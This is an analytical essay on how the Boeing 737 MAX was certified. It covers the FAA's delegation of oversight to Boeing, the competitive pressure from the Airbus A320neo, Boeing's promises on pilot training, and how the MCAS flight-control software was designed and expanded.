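# The Boeing 737 MAX Certification: How a Binding Safety Floor Failed Under Competition, and What That Means for AI Rules

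## Safety floors, and how the FAA came to share certification with manufacturers

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner, the fourth generation of a design that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the first MAX model on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian carrier Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board and bringing the death toll to 346. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification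 of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argues that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in under five months, the regulatory system itself needed repair.

### Why rivals need a common minimum

Airworthiness rules are a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that the law requires of every competitor. The argument for a floor is that competition would otherwise push manufacturers to cut back on safety work, which takes money and, often worse, time. An airline choosing between two aircraft cannot easily see how much of that work went into either.

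Take two manufacturers, A and B, each about to launch an aircraft, with invented figures in millions of dollars. Each earns 50 if they reach the market together. A full safety analysis costs 20. A manufacturer that skips the analysis while its rival does it saves the 20, gets to market first and takes 30 of business from the rival. Skipping also raises the risk of accidents, which will cost the firm 25 on average in compensation and lost orders. The profits come out like this:

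| | B does the analysis | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the analysis** | A 30, B 30 | A 0, B 55 |
| **A skips it** | A 55, B 0 | A 25, B 25 |

A earns more by skipping the work whatever B does. If B is careful, A earns 55 by skipping instead of 30, and if B is not, A earns 25 instead of 0. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and earn 25, although each would have earned 30 if both had done the work. Passengers fare worst, because the table includes their losses only to the extent that a firm has to pay for them.

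Now suppose the law requires the analysis, and an independent inspector checks it before either firm may sell an aircraft. If A skips the analysis, the inspector catches the gap. A then has to do the analysis anyway, at a cost of 20, and loses 30 of business while it catches up, so it ends up with 0 instead of the 30 it would have made by doing the work at the start. Both firms therefore do the analysis, and both are better off than without the law. A manufacturer can sensibly want such a rule for itself, because the rule holds its rival to the same work.

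The gain from cutting corners can return under the same law and with the same figures if each firm measures its own compliance and the inspector mostly reads what the firm's engineers send in. The inspector now notices a gap before approving the aircraft with probability *p*. Against a careful rival, skipping is worth 55 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the 30 from taking care whenever *p* is below 5/11, or about 45 per cent. If A believes that B is already getting its gaps past the inspector, care earns A nothing while skipping earns 25 × (1 − *p*), so A does better by skipping if there is any chance of success.

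Measuring an aircraft's safety involves many judgments, such as how likely a part is to fail and how fast a pilot will react. If a firm that is short of time settles each doubtful question in the cheaper direction, it can end up roughly where the firm that skipped the analysis did, without anyone lying.

The 25 is the number most open to dispute. If *L* is the accident losses a firm expects to bear from skipping the analysis, then skipping pays 80 − *L* against a careful rival, where care pays 30, and 50 − *L* against a careless one, where care pays 0. Either way, skipping is attractive only while *L* is below 50. Above that, a firm would do the analysis even without a law. The Brookings Institution's *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* reports that some analysts place aviation above that line, because crashes tend to follow soon after the mistake and investigators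 are good at establishing who made it. The threat of such losses probably explains a good deal of aviation's record, but in Brookings' judgment it did not stop Boeing from cutting corners on the MAX. One possible reason is that *L* is the loss the firm expects beforehand. Engineers who have convinced themselves that a failure is improbable will estimate a low *L*, so the deterrent depends on the same judgments as the compliance finding.

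### From application to certificate

A procedure with several stages determines how much of the compliance checking a US manufacturer does itself. It starts when the manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate, the agency's finding that a design meets the airworthiness rules. To change an approved design, a manufacturer applies for an amended type certificate, as Boeing did for the MAX.

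The agency and the applicant then settle which rules the design must meet. For a wholly new aircraft, these are broadly the rules in force at the time of application, plus special conditions for features those rules do not cover. For a new version of an old aircraft, the Changed Product Rule determines how many of the newer requirements apply.

The manufacturer next proposes how it will show that the design complies with each of hundreds of detailed regulations, whether by flight test, laboratory test, calculation or inspection. These methods are called the means of compliance, and the manufacturer sets them out in certification plans. Reviewing the plans is one of the FAA's best chances to influence the outcome, because a requirement missing from the plan may never be tested.

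The manufacturer runs the tests and writes the analyses. Someone acting for the FAA then examines the results and makes a finding of compliance. An official committee that reviewed the process after the crashes, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, said that the applicant always has to show compliance and the FAA has to find it. The agency issues the type certificate once it has the findings it needs.

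"Somebody acting for the FAA" need not be an FAA employee. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011) explains that when a private designee has approved a result, FAA engineers can choose how closely to check it. They can work through the test data and reasoning, spot-check a few calculations, or accept the designee's report at face value. The value of *p* in the example above depends heavily on which they choose.

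Design approval is separate from the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs, which confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. A badly fitted part endangers one aircraft, but a flaw missed in design approval is present in every aircraft built to that design. Company employees acting for the FAA do both kinds of work, but MCAS was a matter of design approval.

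### From individual designees to company units

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private persons, and the agency has done so for more than half a century. In engineering, the usual delegate used to be an individual called a designated engineering representative, a company employee or independent consultant whom the FAA itself appointed and who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The FAA also created several schemes for delegating to whole organisations, the earliest in 1956. One let approved manufacturers carry out certification functions, and others covered alterations and major repairs.

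The FAA's practice of sharing certification with manufacturers has drawn criticism for almost as long as it has existed. After a DC-10 airliner crashed in Chicago, the FAA convened a National Academy of Sciences panel, which reported in 1980 that in most cases the agency gave the manufacturer's material only a cursory review.

In October 2005 the FAA issued a rule that combined the organisational schemes into one, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. The agency authorises a company, and a unit of the company's employees does the delegated work. The FAA required every organisation with the older kinds of authority to switch by November 2009, and Boeing's unit has worked under the ODA rules since the switch. During the MAX's certification, the people in the unit who made findings for the FAA were called authorized representatives.

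Most importantly, ODA changed who picked the designees. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported in 2011 that the FAA had approved each appointment under the earlier organisational schemes. Under ODA, the FAA approved the company's selection process, and after two years, or sooner if the company had shown itself capable, the company could choose designees without asking the FAA. Legally, a designee acts independently of the employer when making a finding, but the employer pays the designee's salary and supervises the work.

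The new system also put Boeing's managers and a layer of advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce queries to the agency. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, thought this arrangement prevented the free communication of concerns. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that the old designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they stopped deciding as the FAA would, a check he said was "no longer there."

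There were respectable reasons for delegating this work. The manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any outsider can, and aircraft had become much more complicated. The FAA was also small for the job. In 2015 it had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers, and, as Brookings points out, it struggled to recruit against private-sector salaries. Supervising one organisation takes less effort than supervising hundreds of individuals, and a company that can approve its own routine work does not have to wait for a government engineer. Aviation regulators in other countries delegate too, as do American regulators in other fields. The Department of Agriculture, for example, has handed parts of hog inspection to slaughterhouse employees.

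The stated aim was to delegate well-understood or low-risk designs so that FAA staff could concentrate on what was new or critical to safety. The 2011 auditors found that designees at one manufacturer had made about 90 per cent of the compliance determinations for a new aircraft. Industry wanted more delegation, and in 2012 a joint committee co-chaired by the FAA and Boeing recommended that the agency expand the programme and use it fully.

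The US airline safety record, which defenders could also cite, is weaker evidence for ODA than it seems. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year, and only one passenger was killed. But most of the airliners flying in those years had designs approved before 2009, so the record mainly reflects older certification work, along with better training, maintenance and air traffic control.

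### Forty-odd people and 1,500 representatives

Boeing was large enough for the FAA to set up a separate office to oversee it, the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, near Seattle. By 2015 no other ODA company had one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 employees in the office in 2019, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The Transportation Department's inspector general, reporting in 2020, counted 42, including 23 engineers and three inspectors. Both put Boeing's ODA unit at about 1,500 people, more than 60 for every engineer in the FAA office.

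A small office may be enough if the company's people do sound work and the agency samples it well, so a ratio like that does not prove that oversight was inadequate. The international panel's findings about the depth of oversight are more worrying. It found two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little airworthiness experience. Those engineers also had their own certification work to do. The panel also observed that the FAA at first kept safety-critical areas of the MAX project, including the system safety documents for MCAS, but later delegated them.

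Boeing's main rival, Airbus, answers to a European regulator, so the safety floor under the two companies depends partly on international agreement. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which now has 193 member states, provides for minimum standards, and the FAA audits foreign regulators against them. In *After the Max*, the aviation lawyer Almond notes that these audits cover the use of industry designees. The FAA's assessors check whether the foreign authority has enough technical control over designees, and they ask about even the appearance of a conflict of interest. Almond thinks the FAA's own supervision of designees fell short of US obligations under the treaty when it certified the MAX. Yet he also cites scores from the UN's aviation agency, which found that the United States had implemented about 97 per cent of the airworthiness standards, against a world average of 79 per cent. A country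 could score very well on that measure and still supervise its designees inadequately.

### What the FAA had heard before March 2017

The inspector general's office had been looking into ODA almost from the start. For the 2011 audit, its staff visited Boeing, two makers of smaller aircraft, Cessna and Bombardier-Learjet, and five of the FAA's ten certification offices. One of the three manufacturers, which the auditors did not name, had already begun to choose its own designees. FAA engineers there objected to a designee who had declared an aircraft's fuel system compliant and, in their view, ignored language in the rules that made it non-compliant. The company suspended his authority after nearly a year of argument, during which he kept approving data for the FAA. The agency removed him permanently only after the auditors' visit.

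The same auditors reviewed the FAA's inspections from 2005 to 2008, under the older forms of delegation. They counted 45 cases suggesting that the agency had not read a certification plan carefully before the work began. In one, a manufacturer had no evidence that anyone had performed critical tests on a new engine component. In another, an FAA engineer had not noticed that a plan failed to show compliance with rules on flight controls. The FAA's next scheduled inspection of a company could be a year or more away.

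The FAA introduced a software tool for rating risk in 2007, hoping it would help the agency decide where to focus its oversight, and made it compulsory the following year. The tool gave every regulation the same weight, so breaking the rule on critical flight controls counted as much as leaving off a no-smoking sticker. It rated one project as low risk although the company was new and needed closer oversight. The software also froze, and an assessment could take weeks or months. The FAA withdrew the tool in August 2009 and planned to bring back a revised version in 2011, leaving its engineers to rely on their own judgment in the meantime.

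The 787 Dreamliner, a larger Boeing aircraft, had new lithium batteries, and on 7 January 2013 one caught fire aboard a Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. The FAA grounded the American-operated fleet nine days later and lifted the order in April. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent body that investigates US transport accidents, published its report on the fire in November 2014. The failures it named included the FAA's failure to identify the design deficiency during type certification. Delegation was supposed to leave the agency free to examine new features like these batteries. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure treats the episode as a forerunner of the MAX because both aircraft were developed under ODA, but concedes that the programme did not cause all of the 787's problems. That caution seems right, because a government engineer with no designees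 to supervise could have missed the same flaw.

Oversight of the programme as a whole still lagged the following year. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) covered six companies, again including Boeing. The FAA estimated its staffing needs with a computer model that left out the Boeing office, the largest one. Officials said that Boeing was unusual and that they wanted to improve the rest of the model first. The agency therefore did not know whether the office had enough staff.

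On the quality of the inspections, the auditors found that:

- 70 of the 159 FAA engineers and inspectors on the six oversight teams had not completed the minimum number of inspections in fiscal year 2014
- roughly half of 123 audit findings at five companies concerned minor matters such as paperwork, including a company's use of its marketing name on a technical document
- one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 company designees, had reviewed the work of nine, where a proper sample would have needed almost 60
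- the FAA had reviewed 16 of the 411 designees who worked at suppliers' sites, or 4 per cent.

Four companies' self-audits had recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, and the FAA had no consistent way of using such reports. These findings cover several companies together, so they do not establish how well the Boeing office was doing its job, but they suggest that the FAA often checked things that could not bring down an aircraft.

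The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General called delegation essential and faulted the FAA for moving too slowly towards "systems-based" oversight. Under that approach, government staff check whether a company's people and procedures are sound instead of reviewing individual engineering projects, and reserve their own engineering work for the areas of highest risk. The FAA accepted six of the office's nine recommendations in full and three in part. It promised new tools for targeting risk by 31 March 2017, and it certified the MAX three weeks before that date.

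By 2015 the FAA also had 13 enforcement cases open against Boeing, over problems ranging from tools left inside aircraft to subcontractors falsifying certification records. Boeing settled them that December for $12 million and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. The settlement also required the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit to stop advocating for Boeing, which the FAA evidently thought they had been doing while representing the FAA.

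The bluntest warning came from the FAA's own workforce. In a report dated 6 February 2017, thirty days before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, three unions representing its engineers, inspectors and other staff objected to a planned reorganisation of the certification service. Their position also went against the inspector general's advice. The plan would move staff from review before approval to audits afterwards. The unions expected audits to catch few unsafe features, and only once passengers were already on board. The plan assumed that a company with a large financial stake would always make the right compliance finding, which they wrote "contradicts human nature". They said the Boeing office concentrated on Boeing's certification needs and put little into oversight. FAA management could have discounted the report because unions have an interest in keeping their members' work, but the disagreement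 was real. Auditing a company's procedures will catch bad procedures, and it may well miss a single wrong judgment that has gone through all the proper steps.

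## The Airbus A320neo and the pressure on the 737 MAX programme (2010 to 2017)

The unions' warning about companies with a large financial stake applied to Boeing, which had taken more than 3,600 orders for the MAX by the time the FAA certified it. The competition for those orders began on 1 December 2010, when Airbus announced that it would offer new engines on the A320, the 737's direct competitor. It called the re-engined aircraft the A320neo, for "new engine option". Airbus (2010) promised fuel savings of up to 15 per cent, some of them from new wing-tip devices, and said deliveries would start in spring 2016.

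Airbus' *A320neo* (2011) put the advantage to an airline at up to $12 million per aircraft in net present value, which is the value of all future savings in today's money. This was a seller's best case, and it assumed rising fuel prices. The upgrade was also fairly cheap to develop. Hepher (2010), in *Airbus in $1.3 billion revamp to boost A320 sales*, reported for Reuters on launch day that Airbus would invest just over €1 billion, and described the move as a defence against upstart plane makers. But it also put Boeing in a difficult position. AIN's *Airbus Raises Stakes with Launch of A320neo* (2010), a trade report from the following week, discussed whether Boeing would re-engine the 737 as well.

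### Seven months from "no" to launch

Boeing had been studying a completely new successor to the 737 since 2005. On 14 January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its airliner division, told employees that he did not think Boeing would re-engine the 737, because it was hard to find "a compelling business case". He expected Airbus to have more trouble with its new engines than it imagined. He thought the right answer was probably a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

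In July 2011, Richard Aboulafia, an analyst at the Teal Group, estimated that a new design would cost about $10 billion and re-engining the 737 about $3 billion. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure uses his figures. They were round numbers from outside Boeing, but a Boeing vice-president had put re-engining at $2 billion to $3 billion the year before. The delay from developing a new design may have mattered more than the extra $7 billion. If the new aircraft had arrived in 2019 or 2020, Airbus would have had three or four years to sell a more efficient jet against the existing 737.

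Airbus collected 667 commitments for the A320neo at the Paris Air Show in June 2011, before Boeing had decided how to respond. American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, was also negotiating with Airbus. *The New York Times* later reported that American's chief executive, Gerard Arpey, had called Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, that spring and told him that American was close to buying hundreds of Airbus jets and that Boeing would have to offer an alternative soon if it wanted to keep the business.

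The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure presents this call as the moment Boeing changed course, but cites only the newspaper. That account is probably too simple, because Boeing was considering new engines before that spring. According to GE Aviation's *Southwest Airlines launches LEAP-1B powered 737 MAX*, Boeing and the engine maker CFM had spent several years evaluating engines for both a re-engined 737 and a new aircraft. The call may have settled an existing debate within Boeing.

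On 20 July 2011, American Airlines announced that it would buy 260 aircraft of the A320 family, including 130 A320neos. It would also buy 100 existing 737s and 100 with new engines, provided Boeing confirmed that it would build the re-engined version. Boeing therefore had a buyer for 100 aircraft of a type that its board had not yet approved. Fredericks (2011), in *Boeing plans to redesign 737 engine*, a news report from the day the board approved it, credited American's order with spurring the redesign.

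On 30 August 2011, Boeing (2011) announced commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines, with deliveries to begin in 2017. It expected the 737 MAX to burn 16 per cent less fuel than the then-current A320 and 4 per cent less than the A320neo. It also forecast demand for more than 23,000 aircraft of this size over 20 years, worth nearly $2 trillion.

Albaugh now spoke of "overwhelming demand", though in January he had said that every customer he talked to had a hard time seeing why a re-engined aircraft made sense. He had a commercial reason for each remark, so neither is good evidence of what airlines wanted, and their orders are a better guide.

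### Promises before the design was settled

Boeing had now publicly committed to a fuel figure and a delivery year, and it sold the aircraft quickly on those terms. By 3 November, when Boeing (2011) announced its choice of a 68-inch engine fan, it had more than 600 commitments from eight airlines. Two weeks later it announced its largest order ever, worth $22 billion, for 230 aircraft, 201 of them MAXs. The buyer was Lion Air, which would later suffer the first MAX crash. When Southwest Airlines ordered the MAX in December, GE Aviation counted more than 900 commitments from 13 customers. Boeing applied to the FAA for its amended type certificate on 27 January 2012.

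Selling an aircraft before certifying it is legitimate, because no manufacturer would spend billions on a design without customers, and airlines know that dates and performance can slip. But each sale makes a later change more expensive, because the manufacturer has to explain it to more customers and perhaps compensate them. By 2016, a safety problem that could have been corrected on a drawing in 2011 would have affected the delivery plans of dozens of airlines.

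Boeing also promised airlines that pilots of the previous version, the 737 Next Generation (NG), could move to the MAX without simulator sessions, which airlines wanted to avoid because they are slow and costly. That promise depended on the FAA, which grades the training pilots need to move between versions of an aircraft. Level B training requires no simulator, and for the MAX it meant a course on a computer. Only the FAA could decide whether Level B was enough, and it did not make a provisional decision until August 2016.

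### What the Southwest contract was worth

Southwest was the MAX's first US customer. Its contract of December 2011 put a price on the training promise. According to a letter that the airline sent to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in July 2019, Boeing had agreed to two things:

- If Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably, for any reason, Boeing would pay $1 million for each MAX it delivered to the airline.
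- If the FAA required more than 10 hours of training, or any simulator training, Boeing would reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond 10 hours.

The total under the first promise depends on which aircraft one counts. These are Southwest's numbers for October 2019:

| Aircraft counted | Number | Payment at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Already delivered | 34 | $34 million |
| Delivered, plus firm orders | 280 | $280 million |
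| Delivered, plus firm orders and options | 395 | $395 million |

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. That figure uses the largest total and is better read as a maximum, because Boeing would have owed the money only on aircraft it delivered, and Southwest did not have to use its 115 options. The order numbers also date from three years after the FAA chose the training level.

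The committee's figure also depends on reading the contract to mean that pilots could not fly the two aircraft interchangeably if simulator training were required. One could argue that pilots could do so after a single simulator course, in which case Boeing would have owed only the extra training costs. Given the words "due to any reason", Boeing could hardly have counted on winning that argument, so it faced a real financial risk of uncertain size.

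The $1 million penalty looks modest compared with Boeing's profits. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the penalty would have taken about 7 or 8 per cent of the profit on a Southwest aircraft.

A simulator requirement would also have delayed the airlines. In January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world, and Southwest had three for nearly 10,000 pilots. If each simulator ran for 20 hours a day and trained two pilots per four-hour session, Southwest could train 30 pilots a day and would need about 11 months to train everyone. American had one simulator for 4,200 pilots and would need 14 months on the same assumptions. In the meantime, the airlines would have had new aircraft that many of their pilots could not fly.

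The contract clause is well documented because Southwest itself described it. Claims that the airline played a more active part are much weaker. ch-aviation's *US lawsuit probes Southwest's role in B737 MAX development* describes a class action in which passengers accused Boeing and Southwest of concealing safety defects and suggested that the airline may have tried to deceive the FAA over training. Southwest disputed the claims. Airlines ordinarily want cheap pilot training, and the contract does not show that Southwest knew of any danger.

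### How the training promise reached the engineers

Internal Boeing documents show that managers treated Level B as a fixed requirement years before the FAA's decision. In May 2013 Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, sent senior colleagues a list of risks to the programme, which included keeping the differences training to 16 hours or less of Level B. That September Mark Forkner, later the 737's chief technical pilot, put training "no greater than level B" among the programme's ground rules.

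Boeing had also made this promise to its customers. In March 2014 an employee objected to adding new cockpit alerts because they might raise the level of training required. "We told all our customers MAX will only require up to Level B training," the employee wrote, predicting "very severe consequences" for the programme. That month, Boeing showed Ethiopian Airlines a slide limiting training to Level B, with a small note that this was pending certification. In a July press release, Boeing left out the note and stated that NG pilots would not need a simulator course.

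Some later accounts slightly overstate Boeing's promise about training. Judges in a case involving Southwest's pilots' union wrote that Boeing had presented the MAX as needing no additional training, in an opinion that Boeing (2025) filed with the US Supreme Court. But Boeing's 2014 release mentioned a short differences course.

By February 2015 Forkner was worried that the FAA had not agreed to what Boeing had sold. FAA staff had told Boeing that they could not give even a preliminary view on training until after flight tests expected in late 2016. Forkner asked the programme's leaders to intervene with the agency. He wrote that waiting carried "tremendous risk" and that any training requirement above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers because there were too few simulators. In September 2016, a month after the FAA provisionally decided in Boeing's favour, the company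 gave its technical pilots an award for helping to develop the Level B training.

The goal affected equipment as well as training. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed synthetic airspeed, a system that estimates an aircraft's speed from other measurements as a check on the usual sensors. Boeing left it out of the MAX, although an engineer had raised concerns about doing so. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributes the omission to cost and to the risk that the system would require pilots to train in a simulator. The omission matters more than the slogans and slides because the commercial promise seems to have been a reason to leave out a safety feature.

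Boeing's managers disputed that money was the motive. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme from 2013 to 2018, told committee staff that the aim was safety. He said a pilot might fly an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit, and should not have to remember which aircraft it was. Teal made the same argument and called the training costs minor. Both men said they had taken no part in the Southwest negotiations and were largely unaware of the contract. Leverkuhn accepted that if the MAX had missed Level B, a lack of simulators would have delayed its entry into service and Boeing would have had to compensate airlines in some way.

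The safety argument has some merit, since pilots can switch more easily between aircraft that handle alike. But this is a reason to make the aircraft similar, and it does not explain why pilots should go without practice on the remaining differences. Teal also said that training above Level B "was never really a concern", which is hard to reconcile with his 2013 email.

The managers may well be right that they did not know the terms of the contract. The contract could still affect engineers who had not read it, because it reached them as a ground rule about training that did not mention the money involved. An engineer who proposed a new alert had to argue against that rule, perhaps without knowing how much was at stake.

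### Schedule, cost and the factory

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes an aggressive schedule and close attention to cost throughout the programme. Boeing had reason to hurry. Airbus delivered its first A320neo in January 2016 and claimed almost 4,500 orders and about 60 per cent of the market in *First A320neo delivery opens new era in commercial aviation* (2016). The MAX entered service 16 months later, in May 2017, the year Boeing had promised at launch.

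Boeing was also relying on profits from the re-engined 737 because its larger 787 was losing money on every aircraft built. In June 2015, Aboulafia wrote in *Forbes* that the 787's production losses had passed $26 billion by January and would probably reach $30 billion, on top of development costs.

The broader claim that schedules and costs had come to outweigh engineering judgment rests largely on current and former employees whom the committee does not name. Several contacted its investigators and described a slow change at a company they had once considered an engineer's paradise. They had first-hand experience, and their accounts agree. But they came forward after two crashes, when it was natural to look for signs of decline, and their general impressions cannot show which decisions on the MAX were changed by a deadline. The emails about training are stronger evidence because employees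 wrote them to colleagues at the time, when there was no accident to explain.

Production problems at Boeing's factory came too late to influence the design of MCAS, which the FAA had approved in 2017. Boeing built the MAX at Renton, near Seattle, and planned to raise output from 42 aircraft a month in 2017 to 57 by 2019. Suppliers fell behind, and by August 2018 more than 40 unfinished jets were parked at the plant waiting for engines or other parts. Such conditions can lead to badly assembled aircraft, but the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a refurbished part that a mechanic in Indonesia had fitted the day before the crash.

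### The merger as a rival explanation

Many of Boeing's critics start the story in 1997, when the company merged with its American competitor McDonnell Douglas. Harry Stonecipher, the chief executive of McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president. In 2004 he told the *Chicago Tribune* that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". He added that it was a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money. Critics see Boeing's 2001 move of its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago as another sign of the change.

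The economist William Lazonick calculates that between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, which tends to raise their price, and $17.4 billion on dividends. The total of $60.5 billion is about six times Aboulafia's estimate for developing a new aircraft. Lazonick argues that these payments may have left too little for testing and safety analysis on the MAX.

Lazonick's figures show that Boeing could have paid for more testing, but not that anyone refused a test to fund a buyback, and Lazonick himself says only "may". The figures also start two years after the board launched the MAX, so these payments cannot explain why Boeing chose a re-engined 737 over a new aircraft. The same focus on shareholders might have led to that choice in 2011, but showing this would take other evidence.

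Rivalry with Airbus explains Boeing's 2011 decision better than Boeing's culture does. The culture did not change between January and August of that year, but Airbus sold more A320neos and American Airlines became willing to buy them. In January Albaugh still favoured a new aircraft, by far the more expensive option, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Boeing's managers always chose the cheapest course. Competition also explains the 2017 delivery date and Boeing's eagerness to promise airlines cheap training.

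Competition with Airbus explains less about how Boeing handled its own engineers' doubts. Airbus faced the same competition and also put new engines on an old design. Part of the difference between the two programmes is physical. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled and led Boeing to add MCAS. But competition does not determine how a company responds when an engineer asks for another safety feature, or how much margin it leaves in a budget. The employees' accounts and Stonecipher's remarks bear on those decisions, and would matter even if Airbus had never launched the A320neo.

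The two explanations have different implications for a safety floor. If competition with Airbus caused the trouble, an independently enforced rule should fix most of it, as in the example of manufacturers A and B. If managers had come to undervalue engineering, the same rule would have to restrain a company that wanted to economise even without a rival, and the regulator would need to check its judgments more closely. The training promise involved both problems. Boeing made it to compete with Airbus for sales, then kept to it when its own staff wanted to add things to the aircraft.

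## How MCAS was designed and enlarged (2011 to 2017)

Boeing developed MCAS to solve a handling problem caused by putting large new engines on a low aircraft. Boeing had kept the 737 close to the ground because in the 1960s passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews loaded luggage by hand. The engines of the 737 NG had only 17 inches of clearance, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757, and their casings were flat at the bottom. As the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explains, that left no room to hang the MAX's larger engines in the same place.

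### From the engines to the control column

A wing's lift depends on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Raising the nose increases this angle, and lift increases with it up to a critical angle. Beyond that, the air stops following the top of the wing, lift drops and the aircraft stalls. The pilot then has to push the nose down so that air follows the wing again.

At a high angle of attack, the engine casings produce some lift. On the MAX they were bigger and sat further ahead of the wing than on earlier 737s, so this lift tended to push the nose up, and adding thrust pushed it up more. This tended to bring an aircraft already near a stall even closer to one.

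Pilots could feel the effect in a wind-up turn, a manoeuvre that the FAA requires for certification. The pilot banks at high speed and steadily tightens the turn, which raises both the angle of attack and the g-force. The pilot should have to pull harder on the control column as the turn tightens. In the MAX the resistance slackened, so a pilot who kept pulling could tighten the turn more than intended.

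The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure identifies the rule at issue as 14 CFR 25.203, on stall characteristics, which requires the aircraft to go through this manoeuvre smoothly. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's report on the Lion Air crash, cites a related rule, 25.143(g), on how column force changes with g-force. These changes must not make the aircraft unduly hard to control, and the force must not be so light that the pilot overcontrols the aircraft.

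Boeing's engineers first considered vortex generators, small metal vanes on the wing that alter the airflow. These did not solve the problem, so Boeing turned to software. After the crashes, the FAA and its European and Canadian counterparts evaluated flights with MCAS switched off and suggested that the MAX might have met the standards without it.

### What the first version did

An airliner's horizontal stabilizer is a small wing at the tail whose angle can change. The elevators, which the pilot moves with the column, are hinged to its rear edge. Pilots normally use the stabilizer for trim, setting it so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the column. MCAS used it to change how the column felt. When the angle of attack rose too high, the software moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep tightening a turn.

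The first version of MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, at high speed, and when both the angle of attack and the g-force were above set levels. Airline flights hardly ever meet those conditions. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight and switched to the other for the next.

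Boeing had already built a system of the same name for the KC-46A, a military refuelling tanker based on its 767. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the tanker's MCAS:

- used at least two angle-of-attack sensors
- moved the stabilizer only once per activation
- had limited power to push the nose down
- switched off if the pilot pulled back on the column.

On the MAX, pulling back on the control column did not switch MCAS off. Pilots had to recognise a runaway stabilizer (one that moves when it should not) and carry out the procedure for it. The tanker had a different handling problem, because its balance shifts as it pumps out fuel, but its design shows Boeing knew how to build a more forgiving MCAS.

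### The extension to low speed

Boeing's test pilots later found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders, Leverkuhn and Teal, approved a redesign that extended MCAS to those conditions.

At low speed, air flows past the tail more slowly, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. KNKT gives the new limits as 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed. The low-speed limit was more than four times the earlier maximum, while the high-speed limit had barely changed.

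The extension also removed a safeguard. MCAS no longer needed a high g-force to activate, because an aircraft can approach a stall in straight flight with no unusual g-force. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could now activate it in ordinary manual flight soon after take-off, once the pilots had raised the flaps. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a change from a "relatively benign" system to "a much more aggressive" one. The review's members asked whether poor communication had kept people from seeing the risks of adapting software written for high-speed turns to a different purpose.

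The KNKT report describes one activation on the Lion Air flight in which the stabilizer moved for eight seconds and the trim reading fell from 5.4 units to 3.4. A unit is about one degree, so at that rate a full 2.5-degree activation would take around ten seconds.

MCAS could also repeat itself. The FAA (2020), in a preliminary summary of its review of the MAX, explains the sequence when a sensor kept reporting a falsely high angle:

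1. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down.
2. The pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control column to bring the nose back up.
3. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset.
4. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again.

Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever position it was already in. If MCAS moves it 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot trims back only 1 degree, the stabilizer is out of position by 1.5 degrees after the first round, 3 after the second and 4.5 after the third. Eventually the elevators cannot counteract the stabilizer, however hard the pilot pulls. The force on the Lion Air aircraft's control column reached 103 pounds, above the 75-pound limit in the FAA's handling rules for a short two-handed pull.

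The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found, from its interview with Teal, that when he approved the design he did not know MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

### How severity determines the permitted risk

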